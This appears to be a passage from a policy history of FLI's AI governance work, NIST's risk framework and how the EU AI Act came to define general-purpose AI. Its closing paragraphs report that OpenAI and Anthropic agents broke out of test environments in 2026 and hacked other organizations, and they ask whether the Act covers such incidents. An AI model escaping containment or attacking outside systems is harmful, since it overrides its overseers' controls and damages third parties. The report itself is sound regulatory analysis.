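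About two-thirds of the statements proposed better purchasing practices. The UK government and the World Economic Forum, for instance, advised agencies to keep testing an AI system throughout its life. Protecting rights was a purpose of 27 percent of the statements, and speeding up the development of AI was a purpose of 17 percent (a statement could have two purposes). Gutierrez concluded that governments, as large customers, can create incentives for companies to use AI responsibly.

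Gutierrez, however, counted statements rather than purchases, and only 7 percent of the programs mentioned procurement. An agency that publishes careful advice may still buy the cheapest product. The purposes of procurement can also conflict. France wanted public purchasing to support European industries, which could lead an agency to choose a local supplier over a safer foreign one.

### From voluntary guidance to a call for prohibition

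In March 2023, two months after NIST released the framework, FLI asked for much more than better incentives. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. This was arguably still a request for soft law, since voluntary moratoriums are one type of program in the ASU database.

In October FLI asked Congress for hard law. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), which FLI wrote with the youth movement Encode Justice, supported federal licenses for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks. In 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed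 that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

These positions are hard to reconcile with Gutierrez's conclusion that existing US policy could largely cope with AI, though his caveat about future applications partly allows for them. They do not show that he changed his mind, because the licensing letter carries the names of the two organizations but no individuals, and he had apparently left FLI by the time of the call for prohibition.

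His soft-law work could still have helped FLI's later campaign. A licensing agency needs definitions, tests and people who know how to apply them, and companies that use the AI RMF gain experience with all three. Voluntary NIST frameworks have become binding rules before. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) cites a 2017 cybersecurity regulation from New York's financial regulator as an example. FLI's requests also show some continuity. In 2022 it wanted companies to record how they weighed benefits against risks, and in 2023 it wanted a regulator to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

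But soft law can also delay binding rules, as Wallach had warned. Legislators may see less need to act when companies already follow a government framework. In his 2021 comments, Brown came close to inviting this delay when he advised NIST to consider, in designing the framework, that organizations create soft law to dissuade governments from enacting hard law. That incentive works only if companies believe voluntary rules make regulation less likely, but FLI went on to seek regulation.

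The New York example gives the hopeful reading less support than it seems to, because a financial regulator already had authority over the companies involved and could turn voluntary advice into a rule. No US agency has comparable authority over AI developers in general. Making the AI RMF binding on them would probably take a new statute, which companies could oppose by pointing to their voluntary compliance.

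In 2026 the AI RMF is still voluntary, and NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. People who favor soft law like that agencies can easily update it as technology changes, but this also lets a new administration rewrite it without Congress amending a law.

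## General-purpose AI: defining the term for the EU AI Act

While FLI was commenting on NIST's voluntary framework, the European Union was drafting a binding law, the AI Act, and Gutierrez worked on how it should define general-purpose AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and low), based largely on their intended purpose. For example, software for education or immigration could count as high-risk, and its developer would then have to meet safety requirements.

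Some systems, such as GPT-3, have no intended purpose. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that people could use for almost any kind of writing, in June 2020, ten months before the draft appeared. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the developer of such a system could not have complied with the high-risk rules. The draft required training data with statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system would be used, and the developer of a language model does not know who those people will be.

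If the Act ignored these systems, the duties would fall on whoever put them to a risky use. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, a May 2022 position paper that lists Uuk as its contact, objected that a small European company would then have to make an American company's model safe without being able to see inside it. FLI wanted the original developer to assess foreseeable misuse and have an outside body check the system before release.

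### The Council's definition

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had already begun to add general-purpose AI systems to the draft. The text it agreed on in December 2022 defines a system as general-purpose if its provider intends it to perform "generally applicable functions." Its examples include image and speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation.

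This list is a problem because many simple tools do something on it. An app that only looks for skin cancer in photographs performs image recognition. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought the wording might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, for instance to predict pupils' weights from their heights. They cite a survey in which 45 percent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13 percent were unsure. In the terms of Gutierrez's dissertation, the draft risked both over-inclusion and uncertainty.

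The objection depends partly on how the plural "functions" is read. If a system must perform several functions, the skin-cancer app does not qualify, but the Council did not say how many were enough. The Council's definition could also exclude systems that belong in the category, because it depended on what the provider intended. As Boine and Rolnick point out, a system can be general even if its provider did not intend it to be.

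FLI's own paper of May 2022 had recommended almost the same list of functions, so Gutierrez and Uuk were also correcting their employer's earlier position.

### A definition based on tasks

In a working paper later in 2022, Gutierrez, Aguirre, Uuk, Boine and Franklin considered four ways in which a system can be general:

- **Ability:** the broad kinds of thing it can do, such as processing language or images.
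- **Domain:** the sectors that can use it, such as healthcare or education.
- **Task:** the specific problems it can solve. "Processing text" is too vague to be a task, but summarizing a text is one.
- **Output:** the variety of results it produces, such as essays, pictures or moves in a game.

A system can be general in one of these ways and narrow in another. An image classifier has one ability and one task, but hospitals, farms and factories can all use it. Driving a car is a single task that may need many abilities.

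Generality also differs from capability, which is how well a system performs. Generality is how broadly and evenly a system's competence extends. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is highly capable but very narrow, while a more general system might do hundreds of things badly.

Gutierrez and his co-authors based their definition on tasks. A task can belong to one domain or several, and regulators can compare tasks even when every output is unique. Machine-learning researchers already use the term, as the group noted in a post for the OECD, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*. The draft Act, by contrast, used "function" or "functions" twelve times with several meanings, including a person's role.

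They define a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform a variety of "distinct tasks," either as it stands or after adaptation. At least some of these must be tasks that its developer did not "intentionally and specifically" train it to do. The developer of a fixed-purpose system chooses its tasks before training it, while people choose a general-purpose system's tasks after the developer has trained it.

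The part of the definition about training excludes bundles of simple tools. A voice assistant might combine one model that recognizes speech with others that set alarms and look up the weather. It performs several tasks, but each model does only what its developer trained it to do.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI *model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (Article 3(63)). A general-purpose AI system is a system built on such a model. Recital 97 gives legal certainty as the reason for defining models separately from systems. The table applies the three definitions to four examples. Gutierrez and his co-authors gave the verdicts marked "stated", and the others are inferred from the definitions' wording.

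| Example | Council (2022) | Gutierrez and co-authors (2022) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Arguably yes: image recognition is on the list | No (stated) | No: one narrow task |
| Voice assistant made of fixed-purpose models | Probably yes: it performs several listed functions | No (stated) | No: none of its models is general |
| AlphaGo | Probably not: its purpose is one game | No (stated to be narrow) | No: one narrow task |
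| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes (stated) | Probably yes |

The Council's wording gives different results only for the two simple tools, which is where Gutierrez and his co-authors said it went wrong.

### Where the definition runs into trouble

A regulator would find it hard to verify what a developer "intentionally and specifically" trained a system to do. GPT-4 could play chess, though poorly, and Boine and Rolnick think it probably learned because its training text happened to describe games. If OpenAI had added those games on purpose, chess would no longer count as an untrained task, but nobody could tell the difference by playing against the model. This uncertainty matters little for a large language model, which will have many other untrained tasks. The developer of a more limited system could try to escape the definition by claiming to have planned everything the system does.

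The definition also has no minimum level of competence, so a system that does many things badly still qualifies. Boine and Rolnick defend this choice, arguing that a capability threshold would not measure what people can use a system for, which is what matters for the Act. One of their examples of harm is Replika, a companion chatbot that did not need to be good at many tasks to encourage a man who was planning to kill the Queen of England.

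The hardest problem is that nobody had defined a "distinct task." In its May 2022 paper, FLI described finding skin cancer and finding potholes as quite different purposes. Suppose a developer retrains a skin-cancer classifier to find potholes. If these are distinct tasks, the classifier seems adaptable to tasks it was not trained for, which would make it general-purpose. Gutierrez and his co-authors could reply that both are image classification and therefore one task. But they counted MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and video games, as general-purpose, although developers train it from scratch for each game. If that counts as adaptation, it is hard to see why retraining an image classifier does not.

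### Broader coverage or none

Some critics of the AI industry preferred the Council's broad definition. In a policy brief, the US-based AI Now Institute and researchers from several other organizations argued that the Act should cover a range of technologies, not just chatbots and large language models, and that the Council's definition "provides a good model." More than 50 organizations and individuals joined them. They feared that developers would otherwise use a legal disclaimer to pass responsibility to customers who could not fix the underlying model.

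Gutierrez and his co-authors had the same fear, and their definition was not limited to language models either. They disagreed with the AI Now brief about whether it would do more harm to burden the makers of simple tools with a broad definition or to let some developers of risky systems escape a narrow one. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin gave a good reason to worry about a broad definition, which is that legislators will find it harder to impose demanding rules on the whole category if it includes simple and predictable systems. The AI Now brief's argument is stronger when a regulator cannot yet tell which systems will turn out to be dangerous.

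Industry groups wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act, according to the headline of a September 2022 Tech Monitor article that Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin cite. The draft's logic offers some support for this position. If risk depends on use, the law can regulate the company that uses a language model to screen job applicants without regulating the model itself. But that company cannot retrain the model or inspect its data, so it may be unable to correct a bias it finds. A flaw in one widely used model can also affect every product built on it, and regulating those products one at a time would be a slow way to fix the flaw.

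### Four ways to measure generality

By June 2023 at least five rival definitions were circulating, most based on tasks. One, by Nicolas Moës of the think tank The Future Society, would have counted a system as general-purpose if it could do perhaps ten or more tasks from an official EU list. Uuk, Gutierrez and the Stanford researcher Tamkin concluded that any task-based definition would need a way to identify distinct tasks, and examined four approaches.

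| Approach | What regulators would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many distinct tasks the system could do in principle | Somebody has to write the list of tasks and keep it current |
| Performance | How well it does them on standard tests | Regulators have to decide what is good enough, and developers may understate what a system can do |
| Adaptability | How easily it learns new tasks from few or no examples | Some systems without a fixed purpose do not learn this way |
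| Emergence | Whether new abilities appear as the system grows | Regulators cannot always predict them, and their absence proves little |

The result of the quantity approach depends heavily on which list of tasks is used. A US government database of occupations contains about 19,500 task statements, and it treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks. The database also groups work into about 300 broader activities. The same system could pass a threshold of ten on the longer list and fail on the shorter one.

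The practical argument for adaptability is better. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had customized GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right prompts could get it to do many of the other things GPT-3 could do. A regulator who relied on the company's description of its product as a game would therefore have learned little about the underlying system.

Uuk and colleagues proposed that a system should count as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four measures, though they thought the measures worked best together. This rule makes evasion harder, because a developer would have to stay below every threshold, but it could also let in weak systems. Their example of a weak system is a crude autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it badly. The program would fail the performance test but could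 still qualify by the number of tasks it can attempt. They did not propose any thresholds, so the paper left open exactly which systems would qualify.

### From the proposal to the final Act

The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can be used in and adapted to a wide range of applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed." Gutierrez and his co-authors had noted in May, when the text was still a draft, that its definition resembled theirs. The unusual phrase "intentionally and specifically" appears in both texts, which is the best evidence that their paper influenced the Act's drafting. Proof would require evidence such as a drafter's account or an amendment that cites the paper.

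FLI tried to strengthen the resemblance in July. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) combined the Council's and Parliament's definitions and described the tasks as "distinct", a word they called crucial for capturing only the most disruptive systems. They also asked for outside assessment of general-purpose systems and for checks on the customers who build on them. Gutierrez did not sign this paper.

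The final Act refers to distinct tasks, but the wording has another plausible source. In 2021 Stanford researchers defined a foundation model as one that developers can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks," and Parliament's 2023 text defined foundation models separately, in similar words. The Act's phrase is at least as close to these definitions as to the 2022 paper. The Act's definition omits the most original part of the proposal, the test of whether a system can do things it was not trained to do.

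Dropping that test removed the need to establish what a developer had intended, and the requirement that a model perform "competently" excluded weak systems. But the Act did not say what makes a task distinct. The Commission partly avoided the question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which use computing power as an indicator. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, would narrowly exceed the final threshold.

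Computing power is much easier to check than a list of tasks, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But a model can use a lot of computing power to learn a single task, so the threshold is only indicative. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model that only transcribes speech is excluded even if it exceeds the threshold, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general and competent enough. In those disputed cases, regulators still have to decide what counts as a distinct task.

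The Act's choice to regulate models created a further difficulty. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found that the boundary between a model and a system remains unclear. They give the example of Italy, which suspended ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model.

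### Systemic risk and the code of practice

The Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which may pose systemic risk. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, can put it in this group. The law needed an account of these risks, and the 2024 taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, including Gutierrez, attempted to draw one from academic literature. Its 13 categories include governance failures, loss of control, damage to democracy, concentration of power and harm to animals. It also lists 50 sources of these risks, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility.

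The taxonomy only describes what scholars have written, so regulators cannot use it to determine which risks to address first. The Act also limits systemic risk to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, whereas the researchers searched for literature on AI in general. The taxonomy could therefore include a harm because scholars had linked it to ordinary loan-approval software, even if that harm fell outside the Act's definition.

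In July 2025, independent experts submitted to the European Commission a code of practice that turns the Act's duties into practical steps. Companies do not have to sign it, and Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in another way. The Act thus gives the code the incentive that Marchant and Gutierrez wanted Soft Law 2.0 to include.

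That incentive was weak at first. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers.

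The AI Act's first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, although a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

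The case may depend on the definition. Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The definition Gutierrez and his co-authors proposed had no such exception, although other parts of the Act might have exempted research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.
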